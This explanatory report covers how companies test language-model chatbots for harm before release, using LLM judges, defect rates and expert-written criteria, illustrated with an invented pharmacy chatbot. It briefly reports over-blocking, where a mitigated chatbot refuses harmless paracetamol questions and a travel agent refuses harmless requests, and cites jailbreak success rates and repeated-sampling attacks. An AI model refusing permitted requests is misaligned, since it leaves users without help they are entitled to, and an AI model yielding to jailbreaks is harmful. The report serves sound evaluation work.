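# Human Judgement and Automated Tools in Deciding on Mitigations and Release of Language-Model Systems

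## The steps between testing a system and releasing it

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to reply to whatever a user types. Companies build chatbots, search assistants and writing tools around such models. Before releasing a product to the public, they usually test it for harms such as bad advice, hateful text and, with the most capable models, help in making a weapon. In much of this testing, a second language model now scores the first one's replies. People then rely on those scores to varying degrees when they decide what to fix and whether to release the product.

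Volume explains most of the shift. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people bring healthcare questions to ChatGPT every day. By June, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported billions of health messages a week. The company's physicians had by then reviewed 700,000 example responses in total, fewer than one for every thousand health messages sent in a single week.

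### The model and the system

A test result applies to what the testers tested, which may be less than the whole product. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found that the distinction between "model" and "system" was blurred. They propose defining a model as its trained parameters (the numbers set during training) and its architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses them), and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. A language-model system is therefore the whole product built around a language model, including its instructions, filters, data sources and interface.

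The difference between a model and the system built on it has had legal consequences. In the Chinese AlienChat case, which Sun and colleagues discuss, a court convicted an app's developers of producing obscene material. It faulted them rather than the underlying model because components of the system had drawn out the behaviour. By contrast, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data behind the model. OpenAI regained access by adding disclosures to the service, but these did not address any data the model may already have absorbed.

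### Seven steps, with an invented chatbot

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to offer customers a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms and medicines. It licenses a model, writes a system prompt (instructions that the model receives before every conversation) and connects a drug database. Seven steps remain before the public can use the chatbot: defining the harm, producing test conversations, scoring them, adding up the scores, interpreting the total, choosing mitigations and deciding whether to release it.

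The team has to define the harm it is testing for, because "unsafe advice" is too vague to score. This takes domain experts, people with professional or lived knowledge of the field where the harm would occur. For medical advice, they could include an emergency doctor, a pharmacist and someone who has managed diabetes for twenty years. The experts turn the phrase into statements that a reader can check, such as "the reply tells a person with signs of a heart attack to wait". These definitions, with examples and a scale, make up the annotation guidelines.

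Guidelines differ in form. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) reproduces a set from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which labels a reply harmful if it could enable self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or illegal drug abuse, or if it presents them as positive or normal. Any other reply is "not harmful". The judge in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) instead rates each mental-health conversation from 1 to 10 on 39 dimensions, because some risks build up over many turns without any single reply looking alarming. A yes-or-no label is easier to count but can miss that build-up.

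**The team produces test conversations.** It can write them, collect real ones or have a language model play the customer. *DischargeBench* (2026), a test of chatbots that explain hospital discharge notes, uses simulated patients with a set personality, education level and ability to recall what they hear. Some testers also do red teaming, which means trying to make the system misbehave to find its weak points. The pharmacy chooses 1,000 simulated conversations, with a far larger share of emergencies than a real pharmacy would see.

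An automated judge scores all 1,000 conversations. The judge is a language model instructed to score another model's output against written criteria. When a pipeline both generates and scores the conversations, without a person reading each one, the result is an automated measurement. Microsoft's *Measure potential harms*, a training page for developers, advises scoring a small set by hand first.

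Suppose the judge flags 50 of the 1,000 conversations. Clinicians reading all 1,000 would have flagged 40, including 30 of the judge's 50. The judge has then made 20 false positives (harmless conversations that it flagged) and 10 false negatives (harmful ones that it passed). The false negatives are worse for this product, because in each one a customer who should have gone to hospital got other advice, and the team won't find them by checking the flagged conversations.

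Real studies have the same gap. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, used an automated judge to score 15,555 health conversations that users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated. One author read a sample of 400 and traced all 128 high-risk labels in it to a concrete failure. The authors acknowledge that this check does not show how many risky replies the judge missed.

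**Summing the scores** gives the defect rate, which is the share of test samples scored as violating the criteria. In this case it is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The clinicians' scores would have given 4%. The totals are close only because the two kinds of error partly cancel, and the list of flagged conversations still omits a quarter of the harmful ones.

Adding up scores also involves choices that can be mistaken for arithmetic. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella gave each conversation the score of its worst reply and counted 3 or below on a seven-point scale as high-risk, a cut-off they describe as their own convention. On that basis, between 21% and 26% of conversations were high-risk, depending on the country. When the same scores are counted by person, 52% to 62% of users had received at least one high-risk reply.

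The team then has to interpret the total. The pharmacy's 5% defect rate doesn't predict how often customers will see failures, because the team packed the test with emergencies. It also doesn't measure how bad each failure is, whereas NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), voluntary guidance from the US standards agency, defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences.

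The next step is to check validity, which is whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure. A dispute over ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, shows how hard this can be to settle. Researchers ran 60 clinical scenarios under 16 conditions each. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the tool recommended too little urgency in more than half of the cases that physicians had judged to be emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the 51.6% figure rests on four scenarios in their 16 variants, or 33 of 64 replies. The test prompt also required the tool to answer with a letter from A to D and did not allow it to ask questions.

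The researchers tested one asthma case of their own on models from OpenAI and other companies, running it 25 times with a forced letter answer and 25 times with free text. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of the forced-letter runs and all of the free-text runs. GPT-5.2 recommended it in 4 forced-letter runs and all 25 free-text runs. Two Claude models correctly recommended it in every run in both formats.

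Free text is not simply the fairer test. On the four original emergency scenarios, six models failed in 17% of replies with the original prompt and in 50% with free text. All the free-text failures were advice to be seen the same day, which the judges had to place one level below "emergency department now". Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so its failure rate remains unknown. But their results show that a team could halve or double a headline number by changing the answer format.

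The way people use a system adds a further difficulty. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 participants in the UK medical scenarios to work through. Three language models on their own named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used those models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and did worse than a control group that mostly searched the internet or relied on what they knew. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers examined closely, the participant's first message left out needed information. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are well behind current ones, so the size of the gap may have changed. The finding that matters for the pharmacy's test methods is that simulated patients did better than real participants, and their results correlated only weakly with the real ones.

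Whether a response is safe also depends on who is asking. Advice to fast, for example, is harmless to most adults but dangerous to someone with an ulcer. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella gave their judge the health details that each user had revealed in earlier conversations, it found that about one in four conversations that had looked safe were unsafe for that user.

**Choose mitigations.** A mitigation is any change a company makes to reduce a harm, such as retraining the model, adding a filter, rewriting the system prompt or restricting access. The pharmacy rewrites its prompt to make the chatbot send people to emergency care more readily. When the pharmacy reruns the test, the defect rate falls to 2%. But the chatbot now also sends people with ordinary headaches to hospital and refuses some harmless questions about children's paracetamol. Refusing or filtering harmless requests is called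 over-blocking, and a test made up only of dangerous cases cannot detect it. According to NIST, analysis can show that such a trade-off exists and how large it is, but how to resolve it depends on the values at stake.

The company then decides whether to offer the chatbot to users, delay it, restrict it (to adults, for example) or withdraw it. Many companies set a threshold beforehand, which is a level of measured harm or capability that requires a stated action. Someone must also accept or refuse the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the mitigations. NIST asks organisations to decide whether to proceed with deployment, but does not prescribe how much risk they should tolerate.

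After release, the team repeats the earlier steps with better evidence. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) compares the process with drug safety, where some side effects appear only once a drug is widely used. Reports to a US vaccine database helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and a changed dosage recommendation for young males.

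### How much the tool does

Automation comes in three degrees. At the lowest, the tool produces measurements, such as the 2% defect rate and the list of flagged conversations, and people do the rest. At the next, it also produces a recommendation, such as "ready for release" or "add a dosage filter", which a person accepts or rejects. At the highest, it puts the new version live whenever the defect rate stays under, say, 3%, without anyone looking at that version first. Meta has moved some of its product reviews in this direction.

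The boundary between recommending and deciding is less firm than it looks. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias, so a manager who approves forty recommendations in a morning may be adding little judgement of their own. A tool that decides still depends on human judgement, because people wrote the definition of harm and chose the 3% figure, even though they no longer judge each case.

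A company can automate some release decisions more than others. A pharmacy might let an automated pipeline approve a spelling correction but require a meeting before its chatbot starts giving advice on insulin.

### Accuracy and authority

One reason for keeping people in this process is that experts catch errors that tools miss. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a language model rewrite 60 clinical scenarios in a patient's voice and told it not to add or remove any facts. An independent physician found that eight of the rewrites had changed the content or the apparent urgency. If those eight had stayed in the study, its results would have partly reflected the effects of the rewriting.

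This argument is empirical and weakens as tools improve. OpenAI asked physicians to answer representative health questions with unlimited time and internet access but without AI. A separate panel of physicians rated the answers of its GPT-5.5 Instant model higher and found that the model missed fewer warning signs. Writing a good answer is a different task from judging someone else's, and physicians still did the judging in this comparison. Even so, a company with such results will reasonably ask what each further hour of expert review adds.

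Relying on people has serious drawbacks. At two minutes per conversation, a million conversations would take one reader more than 33,000 hours, or about 18 working years. A judge model, unlike a panel of specialists, can rerun the whole test after every change to the prompt, and a slow review may leave users exposed to a known fault for longer. Experts also disagree. Clinicians who worked on *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots in conversations about adolescent mental health, struggled to agree on how to balance different approaches to safety. In the triage dispute, Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a physician what level of urgency would be right for 15 contested replies. The physician's answer fell within the benchmark's accepted range only six times, although physicians had also set that range. The fact that a human did a check is not by itself evidence that the check was right. Expert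 time is therefore best spent on samples, disputed cases and the criteria themselves.

None of this affects the second reason, which concerns authority. Even if a flawless tool reported that, out of every million customers, the chatbot would lead three to put off care they need and forty to seek it sooner, somebody would still have to decide whether that is acceptable. Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, explains why the numbers cannot settle this. Risk analysts commonly multiply the probability of an event by the number of people it would harm. On that measure, a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths equals a 1 in 10 chance of 10 deaths, since both come to one expected death, yet there can be moral reasons to regard one as worse. The calculation also leaves out who bears the risk and who profits. Most people see a difference between risking one's own life to make a fortune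 and risking someone else's. Here the pharmacy earns the money while its customers bear the risk, and a more accurate judge would not change that.

NIST already assigns responsibility for decisions about AI risk to an organisation's executive leadership, and calls for human judgement in choosing metrics and their thresholds. In US federal computer security, NIST's *authorizing official* formally assumes responsibility for running an information system at an acceptable level of risk.

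The authority argument requires only someone who can refuse and who will answer for the result, which is less than its advocates sometimes want. That person need not be a doctor or read any transcripts. The argument may even permit a tool to decide, provided that an accountable person set the rule and knew what it covered. But products change after the rule is set. A director who approved a 3% limit for a chatbot that answered questions about hay fever has not accepted the risk of one that advises on insulin.

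## How an automated harm measurement is built and run

A chain of prompts produces a defect rate like the pharmacy's 5%, and changing any of those prompts can change the rate. *A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms* (Magooda, Helyar and colleagues, 2023) describes one such chain at Microsoft. Later tools have kept most of its parts.

### Templates, a simulated user and a judge

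The framework uses language models in three roles: the user, the model under test, and the judge. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 served as both user and judge.

Domain experts write the simulated user's instructions as a template with gaps. In a sample template, the model plays someone who is searching the web with a chatbot, mentions having read about a topic and asks for more information in later turns. A list of parameters fills the gaps, for example with John as the person, ZBot as the chatbot, and the Champions League schedule or a 2007 Chevrolet pickup as the topic. For a test of hateful content, the list could contain groups of people instead. The software combines each template with each set of parameters, so 10 templates and 100 topics yield 1,000 conversations.

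The framework only needs to send text to the system under test and read the output, so a team can run the same test on a bare model or on a finished product with its filters switched on.

The judge reads each conversation alongside the annotation guidelines, which include a defect definition (the rule for which scores count as failures). It writes out its reasoning and a score. Ordinary software then extracts the scores and computes:

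defect rate = samples scored above the threshold ÷ all samples

Magooda and colleagues give the example of a violence scale from 1 to 10 on which a score of 7 or higher is a defect. But their formula counts only scores above the threshold, so a team that set the threshold at 7 would not count conversations scored exactly 7 as defects. If 20 conversations in 1,000 scored 7 and 30 scored higher, the measured defect rate would be 3% instead of 5%.

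The threshold for passing content is partly a policy choice. The current evaluators in Microsoft's Foundry platform for developers score hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content from 0 to 7 and by default pass anything scored 3 or below. Direct instructions for self-harm score 4 to 5, so a developer who raised the threshold to 5 to get rid of false alarms would also pass those instructions.

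The judge can also give the same sample different scores on different runs. Magooda and colleagues saw this happen, so they ran the judge several times, for example five or seven, and took the majority value. This reduces random errors but can make systematic ones more frequent. Suppose a judge gets a certain conversation wrong in 20% of runs, independently each time. A majority of five runs is then wrong about 6% of the time, and a majority of seven about 3%. But if the judge misapplies the guidelines and gets the conversation wrong in 80% of runs, a majority of five is wrong about 94% of the time.

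Some newer judges score much more consistently. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), which introduces Anthropic's open-source testing tool of the same name, reports a test in which models scored each of 50 transcripts five times. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5's scores varied widely on some tests. A consistent judge reduces the need for repeated runs, though its scores may be consistently wrong.

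### The check on 266 answers

Magooda and colleagues compared the judge's scores with people's on groundedness, which is whether an answer is supported by the documents supplied with the question. Human evaluators and the judge, GPT-4, each scored 266 answers from 1 to 5. Their scores were identical for 60% of answers, within one point for 80.5% and within two points for 93.6%.

The last figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because two scorers picking numbers at random would land within two points of each other 76% of the time. A 3, for example, is within two points of every score on the scale. Random scorers would match exactly only 20% of the time, so the 60% does show agreement beyond chance. But even a one-point gap can affect a defect rate. If scores below 3 count as defects, an output that a human scores 3 and the judge scores 2 is a defect only by the judge's score.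 The researchers called the analysis preliminary and had not yet measured how often two people agree, which they would need to know to tell whether 60% is poor.

Some of the disagreement may come from the guidelines. The paper describes a score of 1 as "not grounded", but the judge's prompt reserves 1 for answers that the document shows to be false and assigns an intermediate score when the document doesn't settle the matter. If a chatbot adds a dose that the leaflet never mentions, the dose is ungrounded, but nothing in the leaflet contradicts it, so the prompt steers the judge towards an intermediate score. Magooda and colleagues warn that flawed test materials don't trigger an error when the pipeline runs, and it still outputs a percentage.

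### Three models compared

The team then ran its tests on three unnamed models. Besides harmful content, it measured how often the models reproduced copyrighted text and how often jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's rules) worked.

| What the test looked for | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.37% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Violent content | 17.7% | 17.5% | 17.1% |
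| Hateful content | 14.9% | 14.4% | 13.2% |
| Leaked songs | 45.8% | 17.9% | 17.9% |
| Leaked books | 2.75% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Leaked news | 9.6% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Jailbreak: adult content | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Jailbreak: illegal persuasion | 4.1% | 4% | 4% |
| Jailbreak: leaked instructions | 79.4% | 51.5% | 53% |

Magooda and colleagues call all such rates relative. They say the rates can be used to compare mitigations, track a known defect over time and compare two systems on identical tests. The 45.8% does not mean that nearly half of Model 1's users would receive copyrighted lyrics, because the simulated users were steering towards that harm. A rate of 0% would mean only that the model had failed none of the tests in this set, and it might still do harm.

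Yet the same paper suggests that Models 2 and 3 may be more suitable than Model 1 for real products. Suitability depends not only on relative rates but also on what the product is for and how much each harm matters there. A leaked system prompt is a minor embarrassment for one company but exposes trade secrets at another. The paper also concludes that Models 2 and 3 leak less copyrighted material, but their rate on books is twice Model 1's, so a company building a reading assistant might well prefer Model 1.

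Some of the gaps between models may be due to chance. The paper doesn't give the number of conversations behind each percentage. With 1,000 per model, the difference between 14.9% and 13.2% on hateful content would have a margin of error of about three points either way, so it could easily be noise, but the 28-point gap on songs would be too large to explain that way. Models 2 and 3 also score identically on songs, books and news, which the researchers take as a hint that the tests may need expanding. The table is a fair reason to try Models 2 and 3 first in a product that might be asked for lyrics, but that product would still need its own test.

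Magooda and colleagues also advise treating the measured amount of harm as a lower bound on the real amount, because missing a harmful text may be worse than flagging a harmless one. This is a sensible precaution, but the real amount could still be lower than the measured one. They saw the judging model justify scores by citing parts of a conversation that did not exist. Such errors can raise the measured rate, as can a test full of prompts meant to provoke harmful output.

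### When two rates can be compared

Even relative claims hold only under certain conditions. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine attack success rates, which are defect rates for tests made of attacks. They argue that comparing two such rates is sound if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and each rate measures its quantity validly. Two of the paper's authors also worked on the 2023 framework.

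Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published study which reported that one jailbreaking method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, against 31% for a rival. The first method had 392 tries at each request, and the rival had one. A request that gets a harmful answer 1% of the time has a 98% chance of getting at least one in 392 tries. In their own experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B each question 50 times without a jailbreak, using a setting that makes its answers more random. For 83% of the questions, at least one answer counted as a success.

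Using the same judge for both systems does not guarantee a fair comparison. The paper works through a case in which two systems both produce harmful replies half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, against 90% and 30% for the second. A company that chose the system with the lower score would choose the one whose harmful replies the judge misses more often. Judges have made similarly uneven errors in practice. In one study, they often mistook a safe habit of Claude 2.1 for harm but rarely made that mistake with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system, which also allows statisticians to correct the rates.

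The same problem can affect a before-and-after test of one product. If a mitigation makes replies longer or more guarded, the judge's error rate may change too.

Changing how an automated test is set up can change how it ranks models. Gupta and colleagues tested four Claude models under different set-ups for self-preferential bias, a model's tendency to favour itself when asked to choose neutrally. They summarised the results with Kendall's W, which is 1 when every set-up ranks the models identically and 0 when the rankings have nothing in common. It was 0.66 when they changed the number of example transcripts and 0.63 when they changed the length of the conversations, but only 0.38 when they changed how much reasoning the testing model did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every set-up, while the order of the other three changed. So a large difference between models can persist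 under changes that would reorder models with similar scores.

The result also depends on which model simulates the user. Tests compared an ordinary model with a version instructed to grow more cheerful as the conversation went on. With most simulated users, the two scored about six points apart on a ten-point scale, but with GPT-5 as the user, the gap was one point. Gupta and colleagues therefore advise quoting a rate only together with the configuration that produced it.

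### No failures in 1,000 tests

Suppose the pharmacy fixes its chatbot, reruns the test and finds no failures in 1,000 conversations. If the true failure rate is p, and the conversations are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the result does not rule out at the usual 95% level:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

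For more than 30 trials, a shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it when reading reports of operations without complications.

An upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate may not be reassuring, because it allows up to 300 failures a day for a chatbot with 100,000 daily conversations. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million tests without a failure.

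Even the 0.3% limit holds only if the 1,000 conversations are a random sample of real use, and the pharmacy's set isn't, because it contains too many emergencies. A thousand conversations made from ten templates also contain less information than a thousand unrelated ones, because they all lack whatever the templates leave out. The judge must also catch every failure, and if it misses a quarter of them, as the pharmacy's did, the limit rises to 0.4%.

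When a test is harder than real life, the true failure rate is even lower than the measured one for the kinds of failure the testers thought of. The test doesn't cover a customer who types the foreign brand name of a drug if no template includes one.

Testers also usually collect only one or a few answers to each prompt, although a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once with randomness switched off, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it gave 10,000 randomised answers to each. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but less safe after 1,000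 answers per request.

Counts like these require a very accurate judge. If it wrongly flagged just one harmless answer in 10,000, it would report at least one "harmful" answer for about 63% of the requests, even if every answer were harmless. Whatever the exact percentages, rare failures still occur in heavy use. At a million queries a day, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance happens about once a day.

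Generating 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that produces harmful answers more readily, sample answers from that version, and correct for the difference between the two. If the original model is 1,000 times less likely than the unsafe version to write a given harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The average over all the answers estimates the original model's failure rate. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model directly, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. This method requires access to the model's internals, which a pharmacy licensing a closed model would not have. Each estimate also applies only to one exact wording of a request, and innocent rephrasing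 sometimes changed the probability by several orders of magnitude.

### Predicting rates in real use

OpenAI has tried to measure absolute rates of misbehaviour on real traffic. Its researchers have the new model write the next reply in past user conversations, then count how often it misbehaves. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* puts the total at roughly 1.3 million conversations across four models in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at data from its actual use.

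*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares predicted and actual rates for 60 combinations of a misbehaviour category and a model release. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which suits rates that differ by factors of ten or more. This shows that the method can separate common problems from rare ones, but not that each prediction was close, because the correlation would be 1 even if every prediction were exactly double the true rate.

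A harder test compares the simulation with the simple assumption that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of 11 cases where a category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of 9 cases where the change was smaller. The researchers attribute this partly to a fixed bias in their pipeline, which matters most when little else has changed. The pattern is encouraging for release decisions because large changes are the ones a company most needs to anticipate.

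The Decoder reports that OpenAI checks the prediction by running the same measurement on real traffic after release. If the measurement misses some kind of harm, it does so both times, and the prediction can look accurate even though both numbers are too low. The most severe failures may also be too rare to appear. Even 1.3 million randomly chosen conversations with no failure would only put an upper limit of about two in a million on the failure rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as an addition to targeted tests and red teaming.

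It also needs past conversations, which a company launching its first chatbot does not have. Outsiders can partly make up for this by using public conversations. OpenAI found that replaying WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, predicted its own models' real failure rates surprisingly accurately. However, people asking a pharmacy's chatbot about their medicines may differ a good deal from WildChat's users.

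### How much of the pipeline to automate

Magooda and colleagues left open how much of the pipeline can and should be automated. In their version, experts wrote the templates, parameters, definitions and guidelines, and models generated the conversations and scored them. Newer tools also draft much of what the experts used to write.

Microsoft released one of them, ASSERT, in June 2026, and credits Magooda among its contributors. A developer describes in plain language how a system should behave. According to Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT*, the tool expands this description into a list of permitted and forbidden behaviours, which developers and policy experts can edit. It then generates and runs test cases, and a judge scores each result against the relevant behaviour on the list. For agents, which take actions as well as reply, the tool also records each step,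 such as a flight search and the prices it returned, so that the judge can identify the step that caused a failure.

In an internal comparison across five behaviours, ASSERT covered about 1.2 times as much of the intended range as another in-house method and had about half as many cases in which every model behaved the same way. Its demonstration is less informative as a measurement because it used only five scenarios. A travel-planning agent refused harmless requests in two of them (40%) and broke its policy in three (60%), but three failures in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Reporting the two percentages separately is still useful, because a single total would not show that the agent was both too strict and too lax.

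Bloom automates similar steps. Given a description of a behaviour, with or without example transcripts, it devises scenarios, runs them and scores the results. Since nobody knows the true rate of most behaviours, Gupta and colleagues tested the tool on ten models, each of which they had instructed to show a particular quirk. Its scores distinguished nine of them from the ordinary versions. The exception was self-promotion, where the researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one.

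Such tools suit a company with many products to check. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) counts nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. The company describes an internal tool that breaks a risk into measurable parts, writes test queries, scores the responses and calculates metrics, with policy and domain experts involved. The same report acknowledges that Microsoft's own researchers found significant validity gaps in evaluations that rely on a model as judge.

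Editing a draft takes an expert less work than writing one from scratch, but the expert may find it harder to notice what the draft leaves out. The hate and unfairness metric in Microsoft's Foundry evaluations shows what such a gap can look like. According to Microsoft's documentation, the metric has some coverage of gender, race and nationality but none of disability, sexuality or religion. A chatbot could mock disabled people and still get a low defect rate from tests that don't cover disability. The documentation also states that the service takes no automatic action based on its scores, and that a human decision maker should review them before deployment.

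## What domain experts contribute to harm definitions and test criteria

Tools such as ASSERT and Bloom start from a description of the behaviour to test for, but people often disagree about what a word like "harmful" covers. Social scientists have faced this problem for decades with concepts such as democracy and ideology. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who test AI should borrow methods from the social sciences.

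Their framework, adapted from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, has four levels. The background concept is everything people might mean by a term. The testers choose an explicit definition from those meanings, called the systematized concept, which includes the observable signs to look for. Measurement instruments, such as annotation guidelines and scoring rules, apply the definition, and the scores they produce are the measurements. Keeping the definition separate from the instruments lets more people argue about it. A dietitian can object to a sentence in a definition but would struggle to find the same choice in a judge's prompt and a scoring script.

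### "Unsafe dietary advice" at each stage

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot starts helping customers lose weight, and the team worries about "unsafe dietary advice". As a background concept, this could include starvation diets, a meal plan containing an allergen, fasting advice for someone on insulin, encouragement of an eating disorder, or a diet that is harmless but too expensive to keep up. A manager, a dietitian and a customer may each mean something different by it.

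To systematize the concept, the team decides to cover adults who want to lose weight, and to count advice as unsafe if following it could injure the customer. This leaves out the expensive diet. It also leaves out teenagers, who will need a test of their own. Dietitians then name signs that a reader can find in a reply:

- It recommends eating more than 750 calories a day below what the customer burns.
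- It recommends a diet on an exclusion list.
- It gives a plan without asking about illnesses, medicines or past eating disorders.

The 750 figure is invented, but dietitians do write criteria of this kind. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked five dietitians what a good answer to a weight-loss question should contain. The dietitians specified acceptable calorie deficits, and one ruled out ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting. Other dietitians might accept fasting for some patients, so the pharmacy's team has to say whether its list covers only diets that are dangerous for anyone or also those that need supervision.

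Some parts of a concept can't be observed in a model's reply. Weidinger and colleagues split "misinformation" into whether a statement is false, whether people believe it and how it spreads. Only the falsehood is visible in the model's output. Finding out whether people believe the statement takes user studies, and tracing its spread requires looking at the wider systems around the model. Similarly, the pharmacy's three signs cannot show whether customers follow the diets.

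Next the team writes the annotation guidelines, with examples and counterexamples for each sign. A reply that explains a ketogenic diet without recommending it is not a violation, but "Eat as little as you can manage" is, even though it contains no number. In a pilot, two readers disagree about "try skipping breakfast", so the team adds a rule that only a daily fast of 16 hours or more counts as intermittent fasting.

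Suppose a customer who takes insulin asks how to lose weight quickly, and the chatbot suggests a 600-calorie deficit and a daily 16-hour fast without asking any questions. The deficit is within the limit, but the reply shows two of the three signs because the fast is on the exclusion list and the chatbot should have asked about medicines.

The team still has to decide how to combine such results. Suppose two versions of the chatbot each give 100 replies. Version A shows one sign in each of 10 replies, and version B shows all three signs in each of 4. Version A has fewer violations (10 against 12) but a higher defect rate (10% against 4%). If the definition doesn't specify which measure to use, the person who writes the scoring script will make that choice.

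Finally, the team checks validity. Wallach and colleagues describe seven kinds of evidence for it, and point out that comparing scores with labelled examples, which many developers treat as sufficient, covers only a narrow part. Content validity means that the definition covers what matters. A dietitian might notice that a reply recommending laxatives would pass a test based on the three signs. Discriminant validity means that the scores measure the harm and not something else. If the judge flags mostly blunt replies, it may be reacting to their tone. Consequential validity concerns how using the measurement affects people. If the company used the scores to block every reply about fasting, a customer who asked how to take tablets safely during Ramadan would get no help.

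### Measuring without a definition

Many testers go straight from a general concept to a test without first defining the concept precisely. Wallach and colleagues give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping. Both define a stereotype only in general terms, so the crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves, for example, whether a true generalisation about a group can be a stereotype.

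Such gaps cause trouble for the people meant to use the tests. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 practitioners, mostly at technology companies. Representational harms occur when a system demeans some social groups, portrays them less favourably than others or ignores that they exist. All 12 had decided against using at least one public dataset, benchmark or tool, and seven complained that concepts were not clearly defined. One found that many samples in a dataset meant to reveal gender bias in hate-speech detectors merely contained words about gender.

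The same practitioner described getting a test score and then having to work out "when will this number become problematic?" An expert who helps write the harm definition can answer part of that question in advance by describing what a violation would do to someone. Without that description, a team can only compare the score with other scores.

Some practitioners also gave low priority to measuring harms they had no clear way to fix. This is understandable when time is limited, but it means a company's list of defined harms partly reflects what its engineers know how to repair. Harvey and colleagues don't estimate how common these problems are. They got one interview from cold emails to 73 people, and those who agreed to talk may have had more complaints than most.

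### Dangers that an average hides

Experts can also name failures that good performance elsewhere must not offset. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, by Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York (2025), describes a case worked through with the help of a hospital anaesthetist. The cancer drug bleomycin can leave a patient's lungs sensitive to high levels of oxygen for years, and anaesthetists routinely give such levels. If nobody spots the drug in the patient's record, the oxygen given during surgery can cause fatal lung damage.

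In one demonstration, a language model plays the anaesthetist and writes a summary of the patient's risks. Other models play specialists and write their own summaries, and a judge scores how well the anaesthetist's summary matches each specialist's. Coverage of the specialist's risks counts for 30% of the score, critical items for 30%, correctness for 20%, and the recommended actions and the order of the risks for 10% each. Clinicians can set "quality gates", rules about dangers that the summary must mention.

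Suppose bleomycin is one of the gates, and the anaesthetist model's summary lists nine of a specialist's ten risks but omits bleomycin. The summary earns 27 out of 30 points for coverage, but missing the gate limits its score for critical items to 12 out of 30. With full marks for everything else, it totals 79 out of 100, a "medium" grade, even though the omission could kill the patient. A further rule therefore caps the total at 69 whenever a summary misses a major gate, which lowers the grade to "low" and sends the case to a person.

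The cap works only if the specialist model finds the bleomycin. If both models miss it, their summaries can match perfectly and score 100. Clegg and colleagues also criticise vaguer parts of the scoring, such as an instruction to "penalise" inaccuracies without specifying by how much. They report no error rates, so we can't tell from the demonstration how often any of this would happen. But it does show why the pharmacy should fail any reply that gives fasting advice to someone on insulin, whatever else the reply gets right.

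### What specialists write that others leave out

The study with the dietitians also included five maths teachers, ten lay people who had used dietitians' or tutors' services, and five language models. Everyone wrote criteria twice for each of three questions in their field, once after reading the question and again after seeing three AI-generated answers.

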